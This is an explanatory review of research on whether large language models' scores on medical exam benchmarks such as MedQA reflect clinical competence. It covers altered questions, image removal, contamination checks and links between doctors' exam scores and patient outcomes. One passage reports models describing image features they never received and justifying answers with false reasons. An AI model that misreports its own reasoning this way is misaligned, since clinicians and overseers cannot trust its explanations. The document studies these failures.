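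Experienced doctors recognise many common conditions immediately, without step-by-step reasoning, so the contrast that papers on this subject often draw between "reasoning" and "pattern matching" is too sharp for medicine. For patients, it matters whether the pattern is a medical one. White cells with a negative culture point towards chlamydia in a clinic as well as in an exam, but the position of an option in a list means nothing outside the exam.

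### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to MedQA, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They drew 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

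Every model did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two trained to reason before answering, fell least. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57 (93% to 84%) and o3-mini from 65 to 54 (96% to 79%). Llama 3.3 70B fell most, from 55 to 29 (81% to 43%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 questions, though the paper's text and table disagree about which model lost how many.

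The sample is small. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 2.7 to 18.9 percentage points. (The published intervals are all multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so the team may have calculated them on a slightly different set.)

Bedi and colleagues expect too much when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. A student can choose chlamydia from the original list just by seeing that it fits better than the other three options, but to choose "none" the student has to be confident that all three are wrong, without the reassurance of seeing the right answer. People with sound knowledge would probably lose some marks too, especially if they have learned from years of exams that "none of the above" is rarely correct. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall is peculiar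 to models.

Some altered questions also no longer have a clearly best answer. Exam questions often ask for the "most likely" cause or the "best" next step, and once the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible. With chlamydia off the list, for example, one could argue for tuberculosis, which can produce the same urine results. The clinician's check should have caught most questions like this, and the problem may explain why 32 of the 100 failed. But only one clinician made these judgements, so some doubtful questions may remain among the 68.

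A model may also have a habit of picking or avoiding the phrase "none of the answers". Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used the same replacement as one of several alterations. Of the 21 models they tested, only MediPhi-Instruct, a medical model, did better on altered questions, gaining 3.8 points on the Polish-language exams. The researchers traced the gain to the model's strong tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct". Its score fell by 30 points on the English versions. A useful control would replace a wrong option with "none of the answers is correct" and check whether models still find the right one.

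These objections explain part of the fall, but not the differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose "none" on 57 of the 68 questions, so most of them were answerable. Llama 3.3 did so on only 29, even though it had answered 55 of the originals correctly. Llama's success on the originals clearly depended largely on seeing the right answer among the options.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, found the same weakness in eight models on four benchmarks, including MedQA. They altered samples of 100 questions that the models had already answered correctly. When the right answer was missing and "none of the above" was listed as an option, all eight models got many of the questions wrong. When "none of the above" was also missing from the list and only the prompt allowed it as an answer, most models got fewer than 40% right.

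Choosing only questions that the models had answered correctly has two opposite effects. Wen and colleagues point out that it favours easy questions, which makes the models look more consistent than they would be on the whole benchmark. It can also make them look less consistent, because they may later miss questions they first got right by luck, while questions they first got wrong by bad luck are excluded. The team reduced this second effect by taking the majority answer from five attempts.

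Wen and colleagues didn't test any people, but they expected people to cope well with most of their alterations because they thought people mainly lack knowledge, while models mainly fail to apply it. They conceded that human candidates would become inconsistent if "none of the above" appeared beside a correct answer, because of habits learned from exams.

### Shuffled options and reworded cases

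Wen and colleagues found the clearest sign of memorised answers when they shuffled the options. The five large models, with 32 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly still chose the correct answer. The small models often chose the same position as before, even though the options had moved. They did better when the same questions were rewritten as true-or-false statements. The small models therefore had much of the relevant knowledge, but the familiar layout triggered a remembered answer. A MedQA score could thus mislead a hospital that is choosing a small model to run on its own computers.

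Nearly all models, including large ones, became less consistent when they were given extra options or had to judge a single statement without seeing the alternatives. Doctors rarely have a list of possible answers to work from.

Instructions can also contain cues, which can lower a score as well as raise it. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer in its prompt to show the required format, and Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to choose the letter used in the sample. They removed the sample and, where possible, restricted replies to valid answers. Meditron3-70B then rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 42.9% to 63.1%, though some of this gain may come from the restriction rather than the removal of the sample. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, barely changed (75.8% to 75.1%). Meditron's first score was below the 20% expected from blind guessing,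 so the earlier prompt had evidently kept it from using knowledge it had.

For its test with racial stereotypes, Vals AI had GPT-4o write prejudiced views that doctors might hold about Black, Hispanic, White, Asian and Indigenous patients, then insert them into its 2,000 MedQA questions, one group at a time. The stereotypes included claims that Black patients have a high tolerance for pain and that Indigenous patients tend not to follow medical instructions. The medical facts and official answers stayed the same.

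No model did better with the stereotypes than without them. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.1 70B did significantly worse for all five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for Black, Hispanic and Indigenous patients. Vals doesn't report the size of these drops, and they may be small, since a test on 2,000 questions can detect a difference of two or three points. Even so, the affected models included o1, which ranked first on the Vals leaderboard.

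Vals describes no version with a neutral sentence added, so some of the effect could come from any distraction. Its published example is also weak. A 71-year-old Black woman has been tired for eight months, and the inserted sentence describes her as seeming hostile and distrustful. One model chose a vitamin D test and mentioned skin pigmentation and assumed dietary preferences. The reference to assumed dietary preferences is a fair cause for concern, but the official answer, a test for the liver enzyme GGT, was already hard to defend in the original question. Vals defends it as a way to investigate a raised alkaline phosphatase, but the woman's level is 100 U/L, which most laboratories would call normal.

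### Removing the picture

Another kind of test removes information that a question needs. If a model still answers correctly, it must have got the answer some other way. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question had a short case, one or more medical images and a list of options. MedQA has no images, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

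Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* questions. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so the small fall there isn't suspicious in itself.

The stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed needed the picture. Some asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

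| Model | With the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Random guessing among five options would give 20%, or 35 correct answers. GPT-5 got 66 right without the pictures, far too many to be luck. GPT-4o scored low because it usually refused to answer. Refusals count as failures on the benchmark, although a patient would want a doctor who hadn't seen the scan to refuse too.

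Gu and colleagues then looked for the source of the extra correct answers by replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. When all four wrong options were irrelevant, GPT-5's score with the picture rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected for an easier task. Its score without the picture fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the same as random guessing.

That fall suggests that the original options carried information. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the options together can reveal which disease the writers started from. The fall also counts against the simplest form of memorisation, in which GPT-5 links a question's text to its answer, because the answer was still on the list and irrelevant alternatives should have made it easier to spot. But the experiment doesn't rule out memorisation, because many of these questions have almost no text apart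 from the options, and a model may have recognised a remembered question by its original set of options.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which would have been the honest choice without the picture. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%, which suggests that it seldom picked "Unknown". Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, which is about the size of the gain. Gu and colleagues' table shows o3's accuracy falling from 37.7% to 34.3%, although they describe the improvement as consistent across models. The prompt also told models to reply only with an option, which discouraged them from explaining that the picture was missing.

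The results from shuffling the answer options are less convincing, because changes of the size observed on 175 questions could easily be due to chance. After the shuffle, GPT-5 lost 10 of its 66 correct answers when it had no pictures and gained eight when it had them.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that models had learned to associate particular pictures with particular answers, but they acknowledge that some new pictures may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the new picture and kept its old answer would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new picture on at least half of the questions.

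Gu and colleagues found that models' explanations were an unreliable guide to how they reached their answers. Some models described features of images that they had never received. Others gave the right answer with false reasons, or elaborated on an early misreading instead of correcting it. On two sets of picture questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

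### Harder formats in the Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues made the largest set of alterations. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some in both Polish and English, and altered 68% of them in four ways. They used the "none" replacement on some questions. When the options were combinations, such as "statements 1, 3 and 4 are true", they had the model list all the true statements itself. They removed options such as "answers C and D are correct" and asked the model to mark every correct answer. They turned a fourth group into open-ended questions.

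Across the first three alterations, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 77.3% to 47.0%, with a drop of 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. The average score of general-purpose models fell from 62.6% to 25.7%. Lasik and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence.

Much of this fall would happen to a knowledgeable person too. Suppose a question has five statements and a candidate judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is

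0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In the original format, the same candidate could do much better. Knowing that statement 2 is false might eliminate three of the five combinations, and doubts about statement 4 might never matter. The new format also cuts the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in 31, if at least one statement is true. The fall in scores therefore shows how much the old format helped, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge was fake. A human candidate sitting the ordinary exam gets the same help.

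The open questions are a better test of knowledge because a model can't reach an answer by eliminating options. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on them, and the next model averaged 52.3%. The 63.1% can't be compared with Qwen3.5-122B's 77.3%, because the other groups used different questions. Still, it shows that a strong model can produce many specialist-level answers without seeing a list of options.

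Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the open answers somewhat leniently. Of 743 answers that medical experts also marked, it accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. It tended to give credit for overlap with the reference answer and miss errors elsewhere in the reply, including invented medical terms. It could also reject a valid answer based on a different interpretation of the question. The true scores may therefore be a little lower, although the answers in this check came from four other models and the grader's leniency may vary between models.

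### Have the models seen the questions before?

Contamination, the presence of exam questions in a model's training data, is hard to measure. The most direct check is to search the training data for the questions, but usually only the developer can do this. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or compare its scores on exams from before and after its training data ends.

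Lasik and colleagues used the Data Contamination Quiz, in which a model must pick out the original wording of a question from among reworded versions. A model that does this more often than chance has probably seen some of the questions before. The team tested 200 questions from each of three years of the Polish final exams for doctors and dentists. The quiz gives a low and a high estimate of the share of questions a model has seen.

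| Exam year | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5-35B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17.5–18.0% | 8.6–9.5% | 6.6–15.5% |
| 2020 | 18.5–19.0% | 5.5–6.0% | 3.3–12.0% |
| 2026 | 13.5–18.0% | 9.6–10.5% | 4.7–9.5% |

If models had memorised the older exams, the estimates for 2026 should be much lower than those for 2015. They aren't, so the team concludes that contamination is limited and doesn't explain the large falls on altered questions.

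The same figures show that the test has too much error to detect real contamination affecting only a few questions in a hundred. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so its training data could not have included an exam from 2026. Unless that exam reused older questions, the contamination estimate of 13.5–18.0% must be mostly false positives.

A negative result on a memorisation test has other weaknesses. A model may have learned the answer from a reworded copy or a student forum, and so fail to recognise the official wording. Developers may also train models not to recite text, which hides memorised text without erasing it. Lasik and colleagues add that their test covers only the questions, not the answer keys, which are harder to find online. A positive result doesn't prove that the model got its score from memory, because a model can recognise a question and still work out the answer.

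The Polish result is also weak evidence about MedQA, because the complete MedQA set, with answers, has been public since 2020. Wen and colleagues argue that models have probably been trained on any public clinical benchmark, and Vals AI lists this as a possibility for MedQA. The leading models' training data very likely included at least some of the questions, but how much this raises their scores is unknown.

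New questions avoid the problem. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can generate new questions, and ran six leading models on it in a round robin. Someone then has to check that the questions are sound, which is difficult even when people write them. Wen and colleagues suggest drawing questions from a hospital's own patient records, which would also test a model on the kinds of cases it would be used for there.

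### Do newer models fall less?

Wen and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training usually made answers more consistent when questions were altered. It didn't help small models when the options were shuffled, and it made models less consistent on the true-or-false and "none of the above" tests when the surrounding options were hidden. The researchers suspect that a model's written reasoning can reinforce a bad first guess.

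Most of the large drops in score occurred in older or smaller models. Bedi and colleagues tested theirs in March and April 2025, and the models that Vals AI singled out for stereotypes date from 2024. The Polish study included a strong open model from 2026 but none of the leading commercial models. In Gu and colleagues' tests, newer generations performed better even under stress testing, but the gains were modest and the weaknesses remained.

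The most recent study, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on reworded cases. All four were equally good at judging which problems were urgent. But in 5 of 40 cases where the text contained a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a judgement it had originally got right, while the other three stayed correct. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39%, the largest fall among the four.

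Applied knowledge best explains most of the stronger models' correct answers on text questions. DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly all of its score when researchers removed the correct option, and Qwen3.5-122B answered most questions correctly when given no options. Memory and cues probably still add some points, which matters because the leading scores are so close. None of these experiments included the newest models of late 2026, and MedQA scores are based only on the original version of each question.

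## Do exam scores predict how well human doctors practise, and does that carry over to AI?

Even if strong models answer most MedQA questions by applying medical knowledge, it isn't obvious how much that knowledge helps in treating patients. For human doctors, researchers can check by linking old exam scores to hospital records and seeing whether the patients of high scorers fare better. A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast later performance outside the test. The American licensing exam has some predictive validity, though the effect is small. Extending that finding to a language model requires a further argument, which depends on much that doctors do besides sitting exams.

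### Licensing scores and hospital deaths

For some years only one study had linked doctors' exam scores to their patients' outcomes, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. In that study, published in 2014, Norcini and colleagues looked at doctors who had trained outside the United States and then taken the USMLE. Those with poorer scores had higher mortality among their patients about a decade later.

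Norcini's group followed this with a larger study, published in print in 2024, of 196,881 Pennsylvania hospitalisations for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). More than 1,750 family physicians and general internists treated the patients, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). The researchers averaged each doctor's scores across the three Steps. An average one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between a median scorer and one who outscores 84% of colleagues, was associated with 5.51% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital.

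Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same records to separate differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They kept every death and one randomly chosen hospital stay for each survivor. The resulting sample covered 1,744 doctors, 170 hospitals and 150,907 patients, of whom 4,021 (2.66%) died. After adjusting for the patient's age, condition and other illnesses, and for some features of the doctor and hospital, they found that an exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.89 to 0.99).

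An odds ratio is hard to picture, but it converts easily into plain risk:

odds at the average score = 0.0266 / 0.9734 ≈ 0.0273

odds one standard deviation higher = 0.94 × 0.0273 ≈ 0.0257

risk one standard deviation higher = 0.0257 / 1.0257 ≈ 0.0250

Mortality therefore falls from about 2.7% to about 2.5%, or one fewer death for every 640 patients. The interval around the lower figure runs from 2.4% to 2.6%. This difference is very small for a patient choosing between two doctors, but it matters more across a health system. If the link were causal, raising the exam score of every doctor in the sample by one standard deviation would have prevented about 235 of the 4,021 deaths.

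Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Exam scores explained little of the variation between doctors. Abulela and colleagues estimated this variance at 0.19 both before and after adding the scores to their analysis.

### Certification scores among hospital doctors

The best evidence that written exams predict how well doctors practise comes from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam, a certification exam rather than a licensing one, which internists take soon after residency. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) linked the scores of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who specialise in inpatient care, to 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the American public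 insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital, so high scorers did not look better merely because they worked at better hospitals.

Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had a 7-day mortality rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, this is a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 patients. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. At 30 days, mortality was only 3.5% lower, with an interval that nearly reached zero, and there was no clear difference in readmissions. A hospital doctor's influence probably fades after discharge, but the 30-day results are still much weaker evidence than the 7-day mortality result.

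Gray and colleagues also examined "milestone" ratings, in which residency programmes judge each trainee's knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other abilities. The ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had 7-day mortality 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, with a confidence interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray took this as support for standardised exams over evaluators' subjective judgements.

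That may be right about the ratings, but bedside skills could still matter, because supervisors may measure them badly. Every doctor in the study had also completed a residency, so none lacked those skills altogether.

### Knowledge, or what high scores buy?

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a post on a medical education blog, lists nine objections to Norcini's 2024 study. It objects that the researchers had ties to the NBME, which co-sponsors the exam, that examinees' fees paid for the work, and that outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the scores. It also criticises the study's design. The study left out patients who moved between hospitals, and it left out hospitalists even though it measured deaths in hospital. It credited each patient's survival to a single doctor, although emergency doctors, specialists and intensive care staff may also have contributed.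 The post also mocks the effect on length of stay, which was under two hours per standard deviation of score.

Gray's study addresses several of these points by focusing on hospitalists, comparing doctors within hospitals, and using a different exam and a national set of patients. But it still has a conflict of interest, since ABIM makes the exam and employs Gray, and it still assigns each patient to one doctor. Abulela's study isn't an independent check on Norcini's, because it uses the same data and one of its authors, Alex Mechaber, is the NBME's vice president for the USMLE. The authors declare no conflicts of interest, which is hard to reconcile with that job.

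Norcini's group answered the criticism that the effect is small by comparing it with the benefit of low-dose aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke, a treatment doctors consider well worth giving. Abulela and colleagues add that the data cover only part of the range of scores, because candidates who never passed the exam never became doctors. This probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

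Confounding is harder to dismiss. Good scores help people get into good residencies, which lead to better training and better jobs. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed the research for Britain's medical regulator and found evidence on validity in only 24 of 73 papers. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with rates of complaints, but nobody had shown that the exams caused better care. The link with complaints came from a Canadian test of clinical skills, so it is weak evidence about written questions. Gray's comparison within hospitals controls for the advantage of a better current job, but not for that of a better residency.

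Abulela's results may also reflect some leftover confounding. After adjustment for exam scores, the odds of a patient dying were 17% lower for doctors trained abroad than for doctors trained in the United States. That gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of three standard deviations in exam score. It might reflect a real advantage among foreign-trained doctors, but it might also reflect differences in patients or jobs that the researchers couldn't measure. Such differences might also explain some of the association between exam scores and patient deaths.

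Doctors with high exam scores may have better patient outcomes because they know more or because they trained in good residencies. A hospital that hires them benefits either way, but the reason matters a great deal for a language model. A high MedQA score doesn't get the model residency training, so only the part of the link between scores and patient outcomes that is due to knowledge could carry over. No study has measured how large that part is.

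### From a score to competence, premise by premise

The doctors in these studies had all finished medical school and were treating patients, so the results can't show how a candidate with a very high score and no clinical training would do. If the human result did apply to a model that scores three standard deviations above the average doctor, the odds ratio would be 0.94³, or about 0.83, and expected mortality would fall from 2.7% to 2.2%. That calculation assumes that the model is otherwise like the doctors in the data.

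We see the same gap when we spell out the usual inference from an exam score to clinical competence. For human doctors, most of the premises are true enough that nobody needs to state them.

| Premise | For a newly qualified doctor | For a language model | If it fails, the forecast is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the candidate's own knowledge | Secret questions, supervised exam | Doubtful, as MedQA is public | Too high |
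| The candidate also knows what the test didn't ask | Years of courses fill the gaps | Probably true, given the breadth of training text | Too high |
| The candidate can gather the facts that a vignette supplies | Supervised work with patients | The exam gives no evidence | Too high |
| The candidate notices what nobody has written down | Ordinary sight, hearing and social skill | False for text-only systems, partly true for those with images or sound | Too high |
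| Other assessments have caught unsafe candidates | Medical school and residency | No automatic equivalent | Too high |
| A candidate who can do hard things can do easy ones | Usually true | Uncertain | Less reliable, in either direction |
| Work brings the usual human lapses | Fatigue, interruptions, forgetting | Mostly false | Too low |

A young doctor who correctly answers the question about the man with painful urination has probably asked dozens of real patients about their sexual history, with a supervisor correcting her mistakes. She can also notice if such a patient hesitates when she mentions his girlfriend. The exam doesn't test either skill, and doesn't need to, because she has already learned both through training and ordinary life. Anyone assessing a model would have to test them separately.

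Most of the failures make a forecast from the exam score too optimistic, but the last row goes the other way. A doctor who scored well at 26 may have forgotten much of it by 45, or may be seeing the thirtieth patient of a long shift. A model has the same stored knowledge at four in the morning, so its everyday work could in principle stay closer to its exam performance than a doctor's does. (Models do have lapses of their own, such as giving different answers to the same question on different runs.)

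How much the failures matter depends on how the AI is used. The premises about gathering facts and noticing things matter much less for a tool that gives a second opinion on a case a doctor has already written up, because the tool doesn't have to examine anyone. They matter a great deal for a system that talks to patients on its own, which also depends on patients understanding its advice and acting on it. AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) similarly divides the unstated assumptions behind benchmarks into those about the conversation and those about human behaviour and outcomes. It proposes that benchmarks come with cards listing both, so that a hospital can see which assumptions hold for its own use.

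### What people find hard and what models find hard

Examiners can judge a person with a few hundred questions partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easier ones too. Someone who can answer a question about managing a rare hormonal disorder almost certainly knows what a normal temperature is. If models find different things hard than people do, examiners can infer less from a high score about what the models will get wrong.

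García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this by giving 12 configurations of AI models 839 valid questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The configurations were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and with one that asked for an expert's answer. The best configuration got 94.8% right. With blanks counted as wrong, the average candidate got 65.3% on the medical exam, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing.

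The team then ranked 828 of the questions by the share of people who answered correctly, and again by the share of configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was only moderate, at 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), partly because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, which left those questions tied in the second ranking.

To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were uniformly better than people on all the questions but had the most difficulty with the same ones. The simulation, which also accounted for the many perfect scores, gave an expected correlation of 0.63, well above the observed one. It predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, but there were 147. So the models, besides being better overall, had a particular advantage on some questions that people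 found hard, perhaps because those questions depended on obscure facts.

More reassuringly, the study found no question that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong, although the models were so strong overall that the simulation predicted this too. When models made mistakes, they chose the most popular human wrong answer 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked among the wrong options in the same proportions as people. Within these exams, then, the models' mistakes were fairly similar to people's, and the models had no strange gaps in basic knowledge. They did worse on questions with images, even when they received the images.

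The study covers one year's exams and two families of models, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. It can't show whether the pattern extends beyond written questions, and the researchers describe clinical competence as untested in their data. They use a framework from the test theorist Michael Kane, who breaks the use of a score into a chain of inferences: the marking is right, the score would hold up on other questions, it extends to real work, and it justifies a decision. For these models, they consider the marking well supported and the evidence on other questions limited. They had no clinical outcomes to support an inference about real work.

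### Testing MedQA against hospital notes

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that developers should test directly whether AI exam scores predict clinical performance, rather than rely on evidence from human exams. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists have worried about it since the 1950s because they can't measure depression or intelligence directly. Alaa and colleagues think the same is true of "medical knowledge" and "clinical reasoning" in language models. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% tested the models on public benchmarks built from medical exams.

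They explain the idea with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. Researchers can check whether its scores match psychiatrists' diagnoses or predict later episodes, and whether its questions cover the whole condition. A questionnaire that covered only sleep and appetite might predict depression quite well and still be a poor measure, because it would leave out low mood. For MedQA, the equivalent checks are whether scores predict performance on real cases and whether the questions resemble the cases and decisions that doctors face.

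Alaa and colleagues compared models' answers to MedQA questions with their performance on real cases from a large academic hospital. They took questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each to ten doctors' notes that had the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. Llama 3 was right on 56% of the real cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, compared with 48% of all the real cases. For GPT-4, the figures were 29% and 28%. They concluded that knowing a model answered a MedQA question correctly does little to help predict whether it will get a similar real case right.

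Their figures support a somewhat more favourable reading. Cases matched to correct answers make up a large part of all the cases, so the overall average already includes them. It is fairer to compare α with accuracy on the cases matched to questions the model got wrong. If m is the model's MedQA score and β is that second accuracy, then

overall accuracy = mα + (1 − m)β

Llama 3 was right on 56% of real cases after a correct exam answer and, based on its 54% score on MedQA, about 39% after a wrong one. For Orpomed, a smaller medical model, the figures were 38% and about 11%. Exam answers therefore predicted performance on real cases for these two models. The gap was only about three points for GPT-4, but this result is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on the hospital notes.

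Models often failed on a real case even after answering the matching exam question correctly, since α never rose above 56%. The experiment's design may explain some of the shortfall. MedQA questions are multiple choice, but the models had no options to choose from in the real cases. Two patients can also need the same drug for quite different reasons, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may be a poor way to match cases. The models are also old and weak by current standards, with MedQA scores between 49% and 75%.

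The comparison of content gave a clearer result. MedQA focused more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the hospital notes did, and the notes mentioned many more medical concepts per case.

Such checks are still uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks of all kinds, and only about 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, according to García-Hidalgo and colleagues. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to test public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicts real performance, without having to share patient data. Critics would rather measure the effect on clinical decisions directly, or test models in simulated conversations. Alaa and colleagues reply that few researchers can put a model into a working hospital, and that simulated conversations also need to be validated. Hospitals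 would have to repeat these checks as models improve, because even a good benchmark may no longer predict performance once it is saturated.

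## Do models that score higher on MedQA do better on clinical tasks?

Alaa and colleagues asked whether a model that gets an exam question right will also get a similar real case right. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know instead whether the one with the higher MedQA score will do the hospital's work better, and answering that requires clinical results for many models. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) gathered such results from published studies. It found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better, but the link was only moderate, and it was much weaker for some kinds of work than for others.

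### 702 results from 168 studies

Kim and Yoon looked for studies published between January 2023 and January 2025 that tested at least three language models on the same medical task. They ended up with 168 studies, 195 tasks, 85 models and 702 scores. They then looked up the models' scores on nine sets of medical questions, including MedQA, and on six general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

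They compared the models' clinical ranking with their benchmark ranking task by task, giving more weight to tasks with more test cases. By their main measure, Spearman's rank correlation, MedQA had the strongest link of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.59. A second measure, Kendall's τ, is easier to picture because it counts pairs of models. For MedQA it was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this gives

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.76

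If we pick two models from one of these studies, the one with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task about three times in four.

| Kind of task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Information extraction | 0.28 | 13 |

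The kinds of task at the top are the ones MedQA itself contains. Information extraction, at the bottom, means finding particular facts in a text, such as a drug dose in a discharge letter. For these tasks the higher MedQA scorer won about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. (MedHELM and BRIDGE, two larger test suites, look at work with clinical text in more detail.)

The exact figures are not very reliable, since the treatment figure is based on five tasks and the figure for answering patients on seven. Oddly, the correlation was 0.87 in orthopaedics and procedural medicine but only 0.38 in general internal medicine, which had the most tasks (22) and is a large part of any licensing exam.

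### How clinical were the clinical tasks?

Kim and Yoon describe their data as performance in "real-world clinical settings", which overstates how closely the data reflect clinical practice. Of the 702 results, 463 came from multiple-choice questions, and 274 from specialist board exams or quizzes. Most of the others came from written cases, some based on real patients and some written by a language model. As one would expect when comparing one exam with another, MedQA's correlation was highest for board exams (0.76). It was lower for written cases (0.54).

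This objection is weaker than it seems, because the correlation was 0.55 in the 25 tasks where experts rated the models' answers, close to the 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks. MedQA scores therefore predicted more than skill at picking options, although nobody in these studies was relying on the model to care for a patient.

The rankings were also very short, with an average of 3.6 models per task. In a ranking of three models, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but each task adds little information. The researchers also had to guess which version of a commercial model some studies had used, and they assumed it was the latest one available a few months before the study's publication. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.59.

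Another weakness is that 42.4% of the scores on medical benchmarks were missing. Kim and Yoon filled the gaps by imputation, which means estimating a model's missing score from its other scores and from the pattern among other models. To check the method, they hid a tenth of the known medical scores and estimated those too. The estimates were off by about two points on average. When they left out all the imputed scores, MedQA's moderate correlation barely changed (0.60), but it fell from first place behind two of the other medical question sets, which both had correlations of 0.61.

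The team also combined all the results into one estimate of clinical ability per model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o often ranked level with doctors or above them. But the ranking also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, which is hard to believe. Few studies had compared Llama 3.1 8B with the major models, and the researchers warn that its estimate is very uncertain. More than half of the 702 results came from GPT models, and none came from the reasoning models that now lead on MedQA.

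### School arithmetic predicts almost as well

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems with no medical content. Its rank correlation with clinical performance was 0.54, close to MedQA's 0.59 and level with several of the medical question sets. The correlation for HumanEval, a programming test, was 0.52. In about 73% of model pairs, the model with the higher GSM8K score also did better on clinical tasks, compared with 76% for MedQA.

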